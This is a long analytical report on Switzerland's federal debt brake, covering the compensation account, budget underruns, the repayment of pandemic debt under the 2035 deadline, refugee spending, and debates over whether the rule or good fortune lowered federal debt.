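The Swiss Federal Council traced the sources of the credit at the end of 2012, when the normal rule had been in force for six years.

| Source of the credit at the end of 2012 | CHF billion |
|---|---|
| Withholding tax receipts above forecast | 9.0 |
| Direct federal tax receipts above forecast | 2.9 |
| Other forecasting errors | 0.8 |
| Budget underruns | 6.3 |
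| Planned surpluses, after the 2010 deduction | 0.4 |
| Total | 19.4 |

Forecasting errors make up 12.7 billion, or about two thirds. The boom of 2007 and 2008 was stronger than the government had expected, so direct federal tax on profits and incomes brought in more than forecast. The error for withholding tax was three times as large as the one for direct federal tax, and it lasted longer. Withholding tax receipts began to rise faster in 2005, a change that forecasters missed at first and then underestimated for several years.

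Very little of the credit therefore came from deliberate restraint. Governments planned surpluses totaling only 1.4 billion before the deduction, and even spending below budget was mostly due to the way departments handle their money. In 2012 the credit came mainly from the Confederation underestimating its tax revenue.

The dispute about using credits depends partly on whether such errors cancel out over time. The Swiss Federal Council said in 2013 that its forecasts were unbiased and that it expected better methods to reduce the errors. Alliance Sud objects that estimates of receipts have generally been too low, and it is clearly right about the years up to 2011. The later record is more mixed. Total ordinary receipts fell 3.7 billion short of the budget in 2020, and withholding tax alone fell 3.0 billion short in 2021, but total receipts exceeded the budget by 1.9 billion in 2025.

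### Why departments spend less than Parliament approves

Budget underruns are more regular than forecasting errors. In 2013 the Swiss Federal Council expected them to average about 1 billion francs a year and to keep the account rising even if forecasts of receipts were accurate. The account's slower growth from 2012 to 2018, also about 1 billion a year, fits this expectation.

Departments leave money unspent mainly because they suffer more from asking for too little than from asking for too much. The Financial Budget Act requires careful estimates of probable needs, and a department normally may not exceed the amount that Parliament approves for a particular purpose. If the money runs out, the department can request a supplement only for an unforeseen development, and it has to justify the request. Leaving money unspent is much easier to explain. Officials therefore include a safety margin,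 which they set long before they spend the money, when they know least about what they will need.

Departments also have little freedom to use what is left over. Parliament approves money for a specific purpose and a short period, so savings on one item can't simply pay for another.

Spending can also fall below budget for reasons unrelated to caution. The cantons receive fixed shares of some federal taxes, so when one of these taxes brings in less than forecast, the Confederation pays them less than planned. Interest costs can fall below budget too. When market rates drop, investors pay more than face value for existing federal bonds with higher rates. Under the method in use in 2013, the Confederation booked this entire premium as lower interest spending in the year of sale, although the benefit extends over the life of the bond. Unexpectedly high tax receipts also reduce the amount the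 Treasury must borrow, which lowers the next year's interest bill.

The margins make sense for each department but are wasteful overall, because together they add up to a large sum that Parliament might have given to another programme. The Swiss Federal Council acknowledged this drawback, but pointed out that unspent money pays for supplements during the year and that the Council can't eliminate underruns without changing the way the budget works.

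But the pattern broke in 2025, when supplements and overruns during the year were high, including Switzerland's contribution to the European Union's research programme. Higher tax receipts also automatically increased the cantons' share.

### What the government proposed and what Parliament decided

The government originally wanted credits to be usable. Its bill of July 2000 required deficits and surpluses in the account to be balanced out. Later ceilings would fall after a deficit, and after a surplus the government would either raise them or reduce receipts, for instance through a tax cut.

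This followed from the account's original purpose of correcting errors in receipt forecasts. If forecasts are too high as often as they are too low, the balance fluctuates around a stable level and debt stays constant over time. The duty to correct a deficit stops a government from habitually overestimating its receipts. Permission to use surpluses addresses the opposite habit, since a government that habitually underestimates receipts does more than the Constitution requires.

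Parliament examined this part of the bill at length in 2001 and decided that only deficits had to be balanced. Surpluses would stay in the account, with no upper limit and no provision for their use. In the Swiss Federal Council's reading, Parliament wanted to keep open a more ambitious aim than stable debt, and ranked debt reduction above new spending and tax cuts. The political climate may also have influenced the decision. Federal finances had done well in 2000, and the government, worried about looser spending discipline and calls for tax breaks, sent Parliament an additional report before the debate.

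The 2003 relief programme then changed what counts as a credit. Together, the two decisions almost reversed the original design.

| | Government bill of 2000 | Law since 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts above forecast | Credit | Credit |
| Money approved but not spent | No credit | Credit |
| Use of a credit balance | Higher ceilings or lower taxes | None, apart from covering later debits |
| Deficit balance | Lower ceilings | Lower ceilings |

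Making credits unusable was the stricter choice, since it turned every favourable forecasting error into a permanent reduction in debt. The decision to credit unspent money was more lenient because it gave the government a larger cushion against the correction duty. It had added 6.3 billion francs to that cushion by the end of 2012, although forecasting errors alone would have kept the account well above zero.

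A simple example shows why debt tends to fall under the present law. Suppose Parliament approves spending equal to the ceiling every year for ten years, forecasting errors cancel out, and departments leave 1 billion unspent each year. After ten years, debt is 10 billion lower than the ceilings required and the account shows a credit of 10 billion, although nobody voted to reduce debt by that amount.

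### The options weighed in 2013

By 2013 the credit had become large enough for members of Parliament to ask what it was for. The Swiss Federal Council considered three possible aims for the debt brake.

Switzerland could leave the rules alone and let debt continue to fall. It could instead keep debt constant in francs, which would free about 1 billion francs a year for spending or tax cuts. This would comply with the Constitution and require changing only the Financial Budget Act. Or it could keep debt constant as a share of GDP, so that debt would grow as fast as the economy. This would free about 2 billion a year but involve a permanent structural deficit of around 1 billion, which the Constitution forbids.

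The estimate for a constant debt ratio assumed that interest rates would be one percentage point above economic growth. In 2025 the interest rate on ten-year federal bonds averaged 0.3 per cent, below nominal GDP growth of 1.7 per cent. Net federal debt, which was 141 billion at the start of the year, could have risen by about 2.4 billion without increasing as a share of GDP. One year proves little about the long run, but it suggests that the official estimate was cautious.

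The government described two ways of changing the compensation account to keep debt constant in francs. Under one, symmetrical management, Parliament could decide, perhaps every four years, whether to use a credit to raise spending ceilings or leave it as debt reduction. This would suit temporary projects and is close to the bill of 2000. Its weakness is that a credit reflects past luck with forecasts and does not show whether the economy needs more public spending when Parliament decides.

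The other option was to raise the budget ceiling by the expected underrun. If departments usually leave 1 billion unspent, the ceiling would be 1 billion higher from the start. Parliament would regularly approve budgets with a structural deficit on paper, which would normally disappear by the end of the year. Because the extra room would recur, Parliament could use it for permanent commitments. The account would no longer credit underruns, and nobody could draw on its balance. Fischer had a motion to this effect pending at the time.

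This option works only if departments regularly underspend their budgets, and 2025 would have been a bad year for it. If Parliament had approved another 1 billion that year and departments had spent it, only the unexpected tax receipts from Geneva would have kept the Confederation within the recalculated ceiling. The more openly a budget counts on unspent money, the more reason departments have to spend it before the year ends. This effect, which the Swiss Federal Council did not discuss, could make underspending less regular.

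The government set three conditions for any change. The new rule would have to be permanent, because special transitional provisions would undermine confidence in the debt brake. The account would have to keep a reserve for errors in forecasting receipts, for example 6 per cent of the ceiling, as in the rule on large deficits. The change could not apply retroactively, so the Confederation would delete existing credits above the reserve instead of making them available.

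On the 2025 figures, a 6 per cent reserve would be about 5.2 billion francs, so the Confederation would delete 14.8 billion of the present credit. This would not change the debt, since the account is only a record, but it would bring the correction duty much closer, because a series of overruns would use up 5 billion far sooner than 20 billion. The condition would therefore have made the rule stricter about past credits while making it more generous about future ones.

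Another parliamentary request, from Martin Landolt, asked the government to examine whether it could reserve unspent money for economic support in a later crisis. The Swiss Federal Council rejected this more firmly. The reserve would need a third account in addition to the existing two, and a new category of exceptional spending for which the Council saw no clear criteria. The Council also doubted that stimulus programmes work well in Switzerland. Political decisions take time, so the money often arrives after the recovery has begun. In a small open economy, part of the extra demand goes to imports, and temporary measures tend to continue after the recession ends. The cyclical factor already allows deficits in an ordinary downturn, and Parliament can approve extraordinary spending in a severe one.

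The government recommended no change. It argued that lower debt makes the country more resilient in a financial crisis and reduces interest costs, which leaves more room in later budgets, and that the public strongly supports the debt brake. But it conceded that money used to reduce debt can't go to spending that might promote growth, and that the first decade had been economically favourable. If the surpluses began to require painful cuts or higher taxes, the government feared that politicians would look for ways around the rule, and it would consider letting Parliament use the underruns.

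### Does the rule push debt down too far?

Alliance Sud rejects all of this, arguing that Parliament turned a brake on rising debt into a mechanism that automatically reduces debt, which voters did not approve in 2001. The Constitution requires balance over the longer term, but the account has never been negative and still has a credit of about 20 billion francs.

The government largely concedes the legal point. It treats balance as a minimum and agrees that constant debt would also satisfy the Constitution, so the dispute is about policy. Parliament chose to exceed that minimum in ordinary law, and it could reverse that choice without another popular vote unless opponents forced a referendum on the amended Act.

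Alliance Sud is only partly right, however, to blame Parliament's decision to require that only deficits be balanced. That decision did block the use of the 12.7 billion from forecasting errors up to 2012, which the original bill would have allowed. But the original bill gave no credit for unspent money, so the 6.3 billion from underruns would still have reduced debt unless extraordinary spending had absorbed it.

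The critics also cite a promise from the 2001 campaign, when the government told voters that good years should lay the foundation for a reserve and that the extra receipts would help maintain spending in the bad years that followed. Alliance Sud objects that no such reserve exists, since the account contains no money. But the cyclical factor already does most of what the government described, without drawing on the compensation account. The account's credit comes from surpluses larger than the formula required.

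Their best recent example is 2024. Expecting a large deficit, the government cut 2 per cent from spending it was not legally bound to make, which saved 500 million francs, and found about 2 billion in other savings. Much of the 2 per cent cut fell on education, the environment and development aid (Alliance Sud's own field). Receipts were then 1,156 million above budget and spending was 1,141 million below it, and Alliance Sud concludes that the savings were unnecessary.

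According to the Bundesrat, the structural surplus for 2024 was 1,321 million francs, so with hindsight the Confederation could have kept to the ceiling without the 2 per cent cut. If it had made none of the 2.5 billion in savings, however, it would probably have exceeded the ceiling by more than 1 billion. Part of the apparent underspending may also have been delayed spending. Parliament had budgeted 1,150 million in 2024 for a one-off extraordinary payment to the federal railways, but the Confederation made the payment in 2025, reduced to 850 million. The present rule still has a real drawback, because particular programmes were cut in 2024 and the later surplus did not restore their funding.

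Two outside reviews give the critics some support, though neither called for abolishing the debt brake. A federal expert group examined the rule in 2017 and defended it, but Alliance Sud quotes the group's warning that reducing debt also has economic costs and that each further reduction brings less benefit as debt falls. The group also saw a risk to financial markets, because banks and insurers need federal bonds as safe assets, partly to meet regulatory requirements, and a shrinking supply could make these bonds hard to trade. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund advised Switzerland that applying the rule less conservatively would create room for more spending, including spending to deal with long-term economic trends.

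Business groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same surpluses. In 2019 the ordinary surplus reached 3.1 billion francs instead of the planned 1.2 billion. *Finances fédérales*, a commentary by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, calls this good news and no reason to question the debt brake. One good year does not settle the matter either way, since the critics' case rests on the long run of surpluses and the lack of any mechanism to stop it.

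Politicians at opposite ends of Parliament have proposed using the existing credit. In its 2020 paper the UDC, a right-wing party that usually favours strict budgets, called the credit a cyclical reserve that could support the economy after a crisis. Heidelberger reports that in 2022 Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, argued for setting it against the pandemic debt in the amortisation account. Alliance Sud goes further and says that symmetrical management would make 21 billion francs available at once, about 1 billion more than the balance in the accounts.

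Setting the credit against the amortisation account's deficit would involve no borrowing at first. It would cancel part of a duty to save, so later budgets could be larger than under the present rules. Spending the credit directly would mean borrowing the full amount, because the account holds no money. The Swiss Federal Council objected in 2013 that this would reverse the earlier debt reduction and the savings on interest.

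That objection is correct as bookkeeping, and Alliance Sud also says the account is empty. But the objection doesn't show that the borrowing would be a mistake. The critics believe debt is already lower than it needs to be, and the proposal is meant to undo some of the reduction. The case for leaving the credit unspent has to rest on the value of low debt in the next crisis, and the government has never given a figure for how low debt needs to be.

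Parliament has so far left the accumulated credit in place and redirected only new surpluses. The government proposed this approach in 2022 and expected the new surpluses to average about 1 billion francs a year, according to Année Politique Suisse, the University of Bern project that publishes Heidelberger's chronicle.

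## What happened to emergency spending and its repayment deadline after the pandemic?

Parliament redirected the new surpluses because of the pandemic. From 2020 to 2022 the Confederation spent about 31 billion francs outside the ordinary ceiling, mostly on the pandemic. The law gave the government six years to make up for such spending. In 2022 Parliament extended the deadline to 2035, but the deficit shrank by less than 1 per cent in the three years to the end of 2025.

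### When Parliament may exceed the ceiling

The escape clause in Article 126 is meant mainly for events that the Confederation can't control. To qualify, extraordinary spending must reach 0.5 per cent of the ceiling, a threshold of about 300 million francs in 2012 and about 430 million in the 2025 budget. It also needs a majority of all members of each chamber, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

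The Swiss Federal Council justifies this escape clause by arguing that no fiscal rule can cover every possible event. If emergency spending had to fit under the ordinary ceiling, the government would have to cut other services at short notice.

The minimum size stops the government from treating minor overruns as emergencies, but the cutoff is arbitrary. At the 2025 level, an emergency costing 400 million had to fit into the ordinary budget, while Parliament could exempt one costing 450 million.

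### A separate account for extraordinary spending

Until 2010, the government kept no running total of spending under the escape clause. It could therefore respect the ceiling every year, keep the compensation account in credit and still add to the debt through a series of emergencies.

A supplementary rule closed this gap by creating the amortisation account. If the account is in deficit, the government and Parliament must eliminate the deficit over the next six financial years by planning structural surpluses in the ordinary budget. Alliance Sud rightly calls this a tightening of the original debt brake, but the Constitution requires balance over the longer term, and emergency borrowing adds to the debt like any other borrowing.

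The rule is more lenient than the one for the compensation account. The duty to repay applies only when the ordinary budget is in balance, and Parliament can extend the six years in "special cases", which the Act doesn't define. The period also restarts if new extraordinary spending increases the deficit by more than 0.5 per cent of the ceiling.

Suppose the account has a deficit of 3 billion francs and the Confederation repays 500 million a year. After five years, 500 million is left. If a new emergency then costs 1 billion, the whole 1.5 billion gets a new six-year deadline. The government has rejected separate deadlines for each event as needlessly complex and hard to explain. With a single deadline that resets, a country with a large emergency every five years might never reach it.

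Parliament can also save in advance by lowering the ceiling when it expects a deficit in the amortisation account. In practice, the need for 2010, 2019 and 2020 became clear only after Parliament had approved the budget, so it transferred the planned surplus when it approved each year's accounts. The Act didn't expressly allow this until its 2022 revision.

One-off receipts helped balance the account by the end of 2012, and it had a credit of 4.3 billion francs at the end of 2019.

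### What the pandemic added

Extraordinary spending reached 14.7 billion francs in 2020 and 12.3 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Council (Bundesrat) dispatch that proposed the new deadline, *Botschaft zur Änderung des Finanzhaushaltgesetzes (Abbau der coronabedingten Verschuldung)* (2022). The government used only about half of what Parliament had approved for 2020 and just under 60 per cent for 2021. The money went to short-time work compensation, Covid tests and loans to sports and cultural organisations, among other things.

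The Bundesrat gives the later entries in its report on the 2025 accounts.

| CHF million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at start of year | −9,789 | −20,276 | −26,456 | −27,216 | −26,792 |
| Extraordinary spending | −12,331 | −3,998 | −1,070 | −1,153 | −1,536 |
| Extraordinary receipts | +1,535 | +1,592 | +310 | +256 | +610 |
| Surplus from the ordinary budget | +309 | – | – | +1,321 | +1,446 |
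| Adjustment by federal decree | – | −3,774 | – | – | – |
| Balance at end of year | −20,276 | −26,456 | −27,216 | −26,792 | −26,271 |

The spending for 2022 includes the first costs of refugees from Ukraine. An adjustment by federal decree that year increased the deficit by almost as much as the spending did. As with the compensation account, the balance depends partly on accounting decisions.

The deficit in the account also differs from the amount the Confederation borrowed. In 2020 the federal budget had a total deficit of about 16 billion francs. The Treasury raised about 7 billion of this on the capital market and covered the rest by running down financial assets, mainly cash. Gross federal debt rose from just under 97 billion at the end of 2019 to 109 billion at the end of 2021, still below its 2003 level of 124 billion.

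### Why the government wanted more than six years

In early 2022 the government expected a deficit of 25 to 30 billion francs by the end of the year. Repaying 30 billion over six years would have taken 5 billion a year. The government hoped to cover 1.3 billion of that each year with money from the Swiss National Bank. That left up to 3.7 billion a year, about 5 per cent of federal spending at the time, to find through spending cuts or higher taxes.

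In September 2020, before anyone knew the final cost, Parliament told the government to propose a way of dealing with the pandemic spending that avoided tax increases and savings programmes. The remaining options were to extend the repayment deadline, count money the Confederation would save anyway towards repayment, or cancel part of the deficit.

The National Bank distributes part of its profits to the Confederation and the cantons. Under a January 2021 agreement, it could pay out up to 6 billion francs a year, with a third going to the Confederation. In June 2021 the government decided to treat 1.3 billion of its 2 billion share as an extraordinary receipt and credit it to the amortisation account. This needed no change in the law and kept the money out of the ordinary spending ceiling. The Social Democrats and the trade union federation proposed giving the money to the state pension scheme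 instead, while the Greens and Green Liberals preferred to spend it on climate protection and biodiversity.

For the rest, the government put two proposals out to consultation in August 2021. One would have the Confederation repay the entire deficit from future surpluses by 2035. The other would first cancel half the deficit against the credit in the compensation account. The government also rejected three other options.

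| Option | Time needed, by the government's estimate | Main supporters in the consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing law | 6 years | None |
| Repay everything from future surpluses | 11 to 13 years | Swiss People's Party, employers, economiesuisse, 8 cantons |
| Cancel half against the compensation account | 6 to 7 years | Liberals, Centre, 18 cantons |
| Cancel as much as possible | Little left to repay | Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals, trade union federation |
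| Suspend the supplementary rule | Nothing to repay | The trade union group Travail Suisse |

Most respondents wanted to cancel at least part of the deficit. The government chose full repayment anyway. It argued that its low debt before the pandemic had let it respond quickly, and that it should restore that position. It also wanted to interfere as little as possible with the debt brake.

The government objected to cancelling the whole deficit because this would have used up most or all of the credit in the compensation account. A few years of overspending could then have pushed that account into deficit and triggered its stricter correction duty. Cancelling half would have left some credit to absorb later overspending. The government also confirmed that the Constitution allowed a one-off transfer, provided that exceptional circumstances justified it and the compensation account stayed out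 of deficit.

### How Parliament changed its mind

The main question in Parliament was whether past savings should count towards the cost of the pandemic. Heidelberger's *Bundesrätlicher Vorschlag zum Abbau der Covid-19-Schulden (BRG 22.020)* (2025) covers the debate from the first committee proposals to the final vote.

In May 2021 the National Council's finance committee proposed a 15-year repayment period, and there was no majority for using the whole credit in the compensation account. By June 2022 a majority of the committee wanted to use the credit to cover half the deficit and repay the rest within eight years. The National Council agreed and passed the bill by 133 votes to 51, with the Swiss People's Party opposed.

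Before the Council of States took up the bill, the government announced that, according to provisional figures, the National Bank would make no distribution for 2022. This put more than half of the planned yearly repayment in doubt. The chamber's finance committee stopped counting on the money but kept the 2035 deadline, even though several speakers pointed out that repayment would take considerably longer.

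The finance minister, Ueli Maurer, opposed using the credit. He said the compensation account held no money and that offsetting the two accounts would signal a willingness "to loosen the reins" on spending. Supporters replied that repaying the pandemic deficit quickly would give Parliament more freedom later. The amortisation account is also only a record, so Maurer's point about money applies equally to its deficit.

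The Council of States voted by 28 to 16 to leave the credit untouched. The National Council then gave way by 105 votes to 83, after Lars Guggisberg of the Swiss People's Party argued that mixing the accounts contradicted the idea voters had approved in 2001. In 2020, his party had described the same credit as a reserve for use after a crisis. In the final votes, the Council of States approved the revision unanimously and the National Council approved it by 152 to 23, with 17 abstentions. All the opposing votes and abstentions came from the Greens.

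The revision, which took effect on 1 February 2023, requires the Confederation to eliminate the deficit by the end of 2035. Parliament can extend this deadline to 2039 if developments outside the Confederation's control, such as a severe recession, make repayment by then impossible. The old restart rule still applies. For example, if an emergency in 2033 increased the deficit by more than 0.5 per cent of the ceiling, a new six-year period would begin and run until 2039.

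### What the new booking does to the compensation account

Under Article 17e, in the wording the government proposed to Parliament, unplanned surpluses now go to the amortisation account instead of the compensation account. Structural deficits still go to the compensation account.

The government based its forecast of 1 billion francs a year on past underspending, which averaged 1.05 billion francs a year from 2007 to 2021, or 1.6 per cent of budgeted spending. It assumed that errors in forecasting receipts would cancel out.

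Even errors that cancel out affect the accounts, because surpluses and deficits are now recorded in different accounts. Suppose the ordinary budget alternates between a structural surplus of 3 billion one year and a structural deficit of 1 billion the next for ten years, and none of the surpluses is planned.

| Change over ten years (CHF billion) | Old booking | New booking |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation account | +10 | −5 |
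| Amortisation account | 0 | +15 |
| Debt from these results | −10 | −10 |

The debt falls by 10 billion either way, but under the new booking the amortisation account improves by 15 billion, and 5 billion of that comes at the expense of the compensation account. Larger forecasting errors would make the pandemic deficit disappear from the accounts faster, even if they had no effect on the debt. In 2022 Parliament refused to use the old credit to offset the pandemic deficit, but the booking rule it adopted can have the same effect gradually and without another vote.

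The effect has been modest so far. The surpluses of 2024 and 2025 did not make up for the compensation account's debits of 2022 and 2023, but the account still has a large credit. If it fell into deficit, surpluses would go there first, and repayment of the pandemic deficit would stop.

The change is temporary. The government must repeal Article 17e as soon as the amortisation account first reaches zero, and the article expires in any case on 31 July 2040.

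### Spending on refugees from Ukraine

Soon after the new deadline took effect, another large expense began to slow repayment. From 2022 the Confederation treated its spending on people who had fled from Ukraine to Switzerland as extraordinary. This spending came to 1.369 billion francs in 2024 and about 1.4 billion in 2025. The government moved half of the 2025 amount into the ordinary budget, as a step towards its plan to include all such spending there in 2027.

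The case for treating the spending as extraordinary was strong at first, since Switzerland could neither foresee nor control the war. It weakened as the spending became predictable. By the fourth year, the government knew roughly how many people it would have to support, and the spending had become a regular cost of asylum policy. Switzerland recognised this slowly, by moving the spending into the ordinary budget in stages.

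The classification mattered most when Parliament set the budget. The 2025 budget was only 29 million below the ordinary ceiling, so it would have exceeded the ceiling by 671 million if the 700 million for refugees booked as extraordinary had counted as ordinary spending. For 2026, the Federal Finance Administration's budget, *Voranschlag 2026 mit IAFP 2027–2029*, attributes the planned surplus of 108 million partly to the extraordinary booking. *EP27 in vollem Umfang nötig* (2025), from the business federation economiesuisse, goes further and maintains that only special effects allow the 2026 budget to comply with the debt brake. The extraordinary item for 2026, at 470 million, is also close to the legal minimum for extraordinary spending, which is about 450 million on a budget of some 91 billion.

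With hindsight, the ordinary budget had more room than these plans suggested. The structural surplus of 1,321 million in 2024 would have covered all but 48 million of that year's refugee spending. The 2025 surplus was about twice the part of that year's refugee spending classed as extraordinary. The government couldn't have known this when it drew up the budgets, and much of the 2025 surplus came from the unexpected Geneva tax receipts. But the spending had the same effect on debt whether it was classed as ordinary or extraordinary. Classing it as extraordinary spared other programmes from cuts and added the cost to the amortisation account, where it offset much of the repayment.

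### How far repayment has come

Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, the deficit in the amortisation account shrank by 185 million francs. At the planned rate of 2.3 billion a year, it would have shrunk by 6.9 billion.

| Average per year (CHF million) | Plan of March 2022 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary National Bank distributions | +1,300 | +111 |
| Surpluses from the ordinary budget | +1,000 | +922 |
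| Other extraordinary receipts | None assumed | +281 |
| Extraordinary spending | None assumed | −1,253 |
| Change in the balance | +2,300 | +62 |

The ordinary surpluses were close to the plan. The National Bank made no distribution in 2023 or 2024. In 2025 it paid the Confederation 1 billion francs, of which 333 million counted as extraordinary. Other one-off receipts helped a little. In 2025 the Confederation received 237 million francs as its share of the value of unexchanged banknotes from a series recalled in 2000. The next such payment is due in 2046. The Confederation also received special dividends from the sale of parts of the defence and aerospace company RUAG, until Parliament stopped the sale of its space business.

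New extraordinary spending exceeded the total ordinary surpluses. Apart from spending on refugees, the largest item was the 850 million for the federal railways to compensate for losses in long-distance traffic from 2020 to 2022. Pandemic costs were therefore still reaching the account five years after the pandemic began.

Some of this pressure is easing. According to EFV's *Voranschlag 2026* (2025), the budget that Parliament adopted in December 2025 contains 364 million in extraordinary receipts for 2026, compared with the 470 million for refugees. The Federal Finance Administration expects no extraordinary spending in 2027, for the first time in seven years. It also expects the National Bank to keep paying 1 billion a year, with 333 million of it again going to the amortisation account.

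Even so, the deadline looks hard to meet. Eliminating 26.3 billion in the ten years from 2026 to 2035 requires an average of 2.6 billion a year. Annual budget underruns of 1 billion plus the National Bank's 333 million would cover about half of that. At that pace repayment would take almost 20 years, until about 2045, well beyond even the extended deadline of 2039. Larger National Bank distributions or more windfalls like the one from Geneva could shorten this considerably, and another emergency would lengthen it.

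If Parliament had cancelled half the deficit at the end of 2022, about 13 billion would now remain. The same 1.3 billion a year would be enough to meet the 2035 deadline, and the compensation account would still have a credit of nearly 7 billion. Actual debt would be the same. Supporters of the offset therefore had a better case than the government acknowledged, because a smaller target that ordinary budgets can meet may be more credible than a full one that Parliament must keep postponing.

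### Was the rule bent, or did it work as designed?

Savings of 3.7 billion a year would have been painful and might have slowed the recovery, but Parliament rejected them as a matter of policy before the government had worked out what they would involve. Alliance Sud therefore overstates the case when it concludes that the first serious test proved the six-year repayment rule impossible to follow. The official accounts also contradict its claim that Parliament entered only part of the extraordinary spending in the amortisation account. They show the full amount debited for every year from 2021, and the fall of about 14.1 billion in the balance during 2020 is consistent with that year's spending of 14.7 billion, less some credits.

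A stronger criticism is that the revision repays the pandemic deficit with budget underruns, which requires no additional saving. Underruns would have reduced the debt by about 1 billion a year under the old rules too, and the compensation account would have recorded the reduction. The only further contribution is the National Bank money, which could otherwise have raised the ordinary ceiling, and in 2025 it was less than 0.4 per cent of federal spending. Under the original rule, planned surpluses would have repaid the pandemic deficit while underruns continued to reduce the debt separately.

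The government argues that the lawmakers who wrote the supplementary rule never expected an emergency of this size. They also gave Parliament the power to extend the deadline, so a longer period was part of the design. The government chose to amend the law because it wanted such a long extension to be transparent and binding. This fairly answers the charge that Parliament broke the rule, but it doesn't explain why Parliament kept the 2035 deadline after learning that the largest source of repayment might fail.

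The escape clause worked well. It let Parliament approve very large sums within months without having to cut ordinary programmes. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, still presents the debt brake as a tool of crisis preparation, citing the pandemic and Swiss support for Ukraine (Le News, *Swiss finance minister defends austerity despite surprise surplus in 2025*, 2026). Alliance Sud replies that the debt brake was irrelevant to the pandemic response, because the Confederation paid for the response by borrowing and could have borrowed as much even if its debt had been higher. Neither claim affects the value of the amortisation account as a record. It still shows a deficit of 26.3 billion francs, and it would show nothing if Parliament had suspended the rule, as Travail Suisse proposed.

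The pandemic deficit is still on record, but the duty to repay it has weakened. In the first three years after the revision, no one had to cut a programme or raise a tax specifically to repay it. That could change as the 2035 deadline approaches. The government cites a severe recession or similar economic damage as an example of a reason for further delay, and a run of small National Bank distributions would not clearly qualify. Without such a reason, Parliament would have to plan real surpluses, reconsider using the compensation account's credit, or amend the law again.

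## Did the rule restrain spending, or did good fortune?

Fast growth and unexpected tax receipts produced most of the surpluses that reduced federal debt, and the debt brake made it harder for Parliament to spend that money as it came in. Published estimates of the rule's effect are large but probably too high, and none isolates the effect of the compensation account.

### What happened to the debt

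Gross federal debt fell from 130 billion francs in 2005 to 112 billion in 2012, according to the Swiss Federal Council. Measuring from 2005 overstates the fall under the rule, because debt was still rising during the rule's first three years. Beljean and Geier, economists at the Federal Finance Administration, measure from the end of 2002, just before the rule took effect, and find a fall of about 12 billion over ten years. Debt fell from 28.2 to 19.5 per cent of GDP in the same period.

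Economic growth accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in this ratio. If debt had stayed at about 124 billion, its level at the end of 2002, growth alone would have lowered the ratio to about 21.6 per cent. The Confederation did not have to repay any debt to achieve that much, but it did have to stop adding to it, which it had failed to do in the 1990s.

One-off income doesn't explain the result. The Confederation received large sums in these years, including from gold sales, but passed the gold money on to the state pension fund. Beljean and Geier calculate that extraordinary items added 1.8 billion to the debt between 2003 and 2011.

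Gross debt continued to fall until the pandemic, when new borrowing raised it to 109 billion by the end of 2021. The latest official figures use net debt, which stood at 141 billion at the start of 2025, or roughly a sixth of GDP. The Federal Finance Administration's *Staatsrechnung 2025* reports a surplus of 259 million for that year, which barely changed the debt. The gross and net figures aren't directly comparable. Deficits since 2021 are far too small to explain the gap, so the net measure probably includes liabilities that the gross measure left out.

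### Growth, tax receipts and interest rates

*The wrong role model* (Paetz and Truger, 2015), a preliminary paper by two German economists, makes the most detailed case for good fortune. They point out that the Swiss economy grew by almost 15 per cent in real terms in the five years from 2004 to 2008, compared with 13.5 per cent in the whole decade before. Few people expected this. When drawing up budgets, federal officials generally overestimated growth between 1991 and 2002, then underestimated it in the years after the rule's introduction.

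Falling interest rates also helped. Swiss long-term rates had been falling since the early 1990s, and rates fell in other countries too, whether or not they had strict rules or low debt. Advocates of fiscal rules often credit them with lowering a government's borrowing costs, but Paetz and Truger reasonably conclude that cheap borrowing was more a cause of the good result than a consequence of the rule.

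The third piece of luck was the withholding tax, which brought in far more than officials expected. Beljean and Geier find that its receipts don't follow economic growth and can be only partly explained even in hindsight. They also tested the errors in forecasts of total receipts and found no statistically significant bias, either from 2003 to 2011 or over the longer period from 1990. With so few years of data, the result is consistent with either luck or a modest tendency to underestimate.

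Paetz and Truger simulated the debt brake from 2004 to 2013 with weaker growth to see what would have happened without the boom. In their moderate scenario, GDP grows by 1 per cent in 2004 and by between 1.5 and 1.8 per cent a year in the next three years. Their crisis scenario starts with a contraction of 0.5 per cent. They assume that each franc of spending cuts reduces GDP by one franc, and they recalculate trend GDP and the cyclical factor every year.

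In every scenario, federal debt roughly stabilises in francs instead of falling. The cyclical factor also starts to drop and forces cuts while the economy is still weak, which supports the Swiss Trade Union Federation's criticism of the filter. The direct damage to GDP is moderate in most scenarios because the rule covers only the federal budget, but it becomes serious if the cantons and municipalities also cut spending.

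These simulations support the claim that the boom produced the fall in debt. But in them, debt also stays steady through a weak decade, which is the rule's purpose and which Switzerland failed to achieve in the weak 1990s. They can't prove that the rule would have kept debt steady, because they assume that the government would have obeyed it. In 2003, when the rule first required painful cuts, Parliament changed the law to allow more time.

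Growth and the rule may not be wholly separate explanations either. Koné (2024), in *Balanced Budget Rule and Economic Growth*, finds that the rule raised Swiss growth between 2003 and 2018. The proposed mechanism is that lower public debt leaves more room for private investment. If this is right, the rule caused some of the growth that looks like good fortune. But this mechanism can hardly explain a boom that began within a year or two of the rule's introduction, while federal debt was still rising.

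### What changed in the way the Confederation spent money

Governments don't always save the extra revenue from a boom. Beljean and Geier compare the boom of 2005 to 2008 with those of the 1980s. In the earlier booms, politicians spent rising receipts on new tasks and projects, then had to make cuts in the recessions that followed. In the later boom, under the debt brake, the Confederation ran large surpluses. They admit that they have too few years of data for a robust statistical test.

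Figures from Paetz and Truger, who are sceptical of the rule, support the same conclusion. Ordinary federal spending grew by 2.9 per cent a year from 1993 to 2002, faster than nominal GDP, which grew by 2.2 per cent. From 2003 to 2012, spending growth slowed to 2.1 per cent a year even though nominal GDP growth rose to 2.9 per cent.

If spending had continued to grow by 2.9 per cent a year, it would have reached about 66 billion francs in 2012 instead of 61 billion. The extra spending over the ten years would have added about 25 billion to the debt, before interest. By this rough calculation, debt would have been about 24 per cent of GDP in 2012, compared with the actual 19.5 per cent.

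This calculation gives only a rough sense of the size of the rule's effect. Federal policy had already become tighter in the second half of the 1990s, so spending might have slowed without the rule. But a government without a ceiling might have spent much more during the boom than its predecessors had spent in the lean 1990s. The formal studies produce much larger estimates.

### Comparing Switzerland with a synthetic twin

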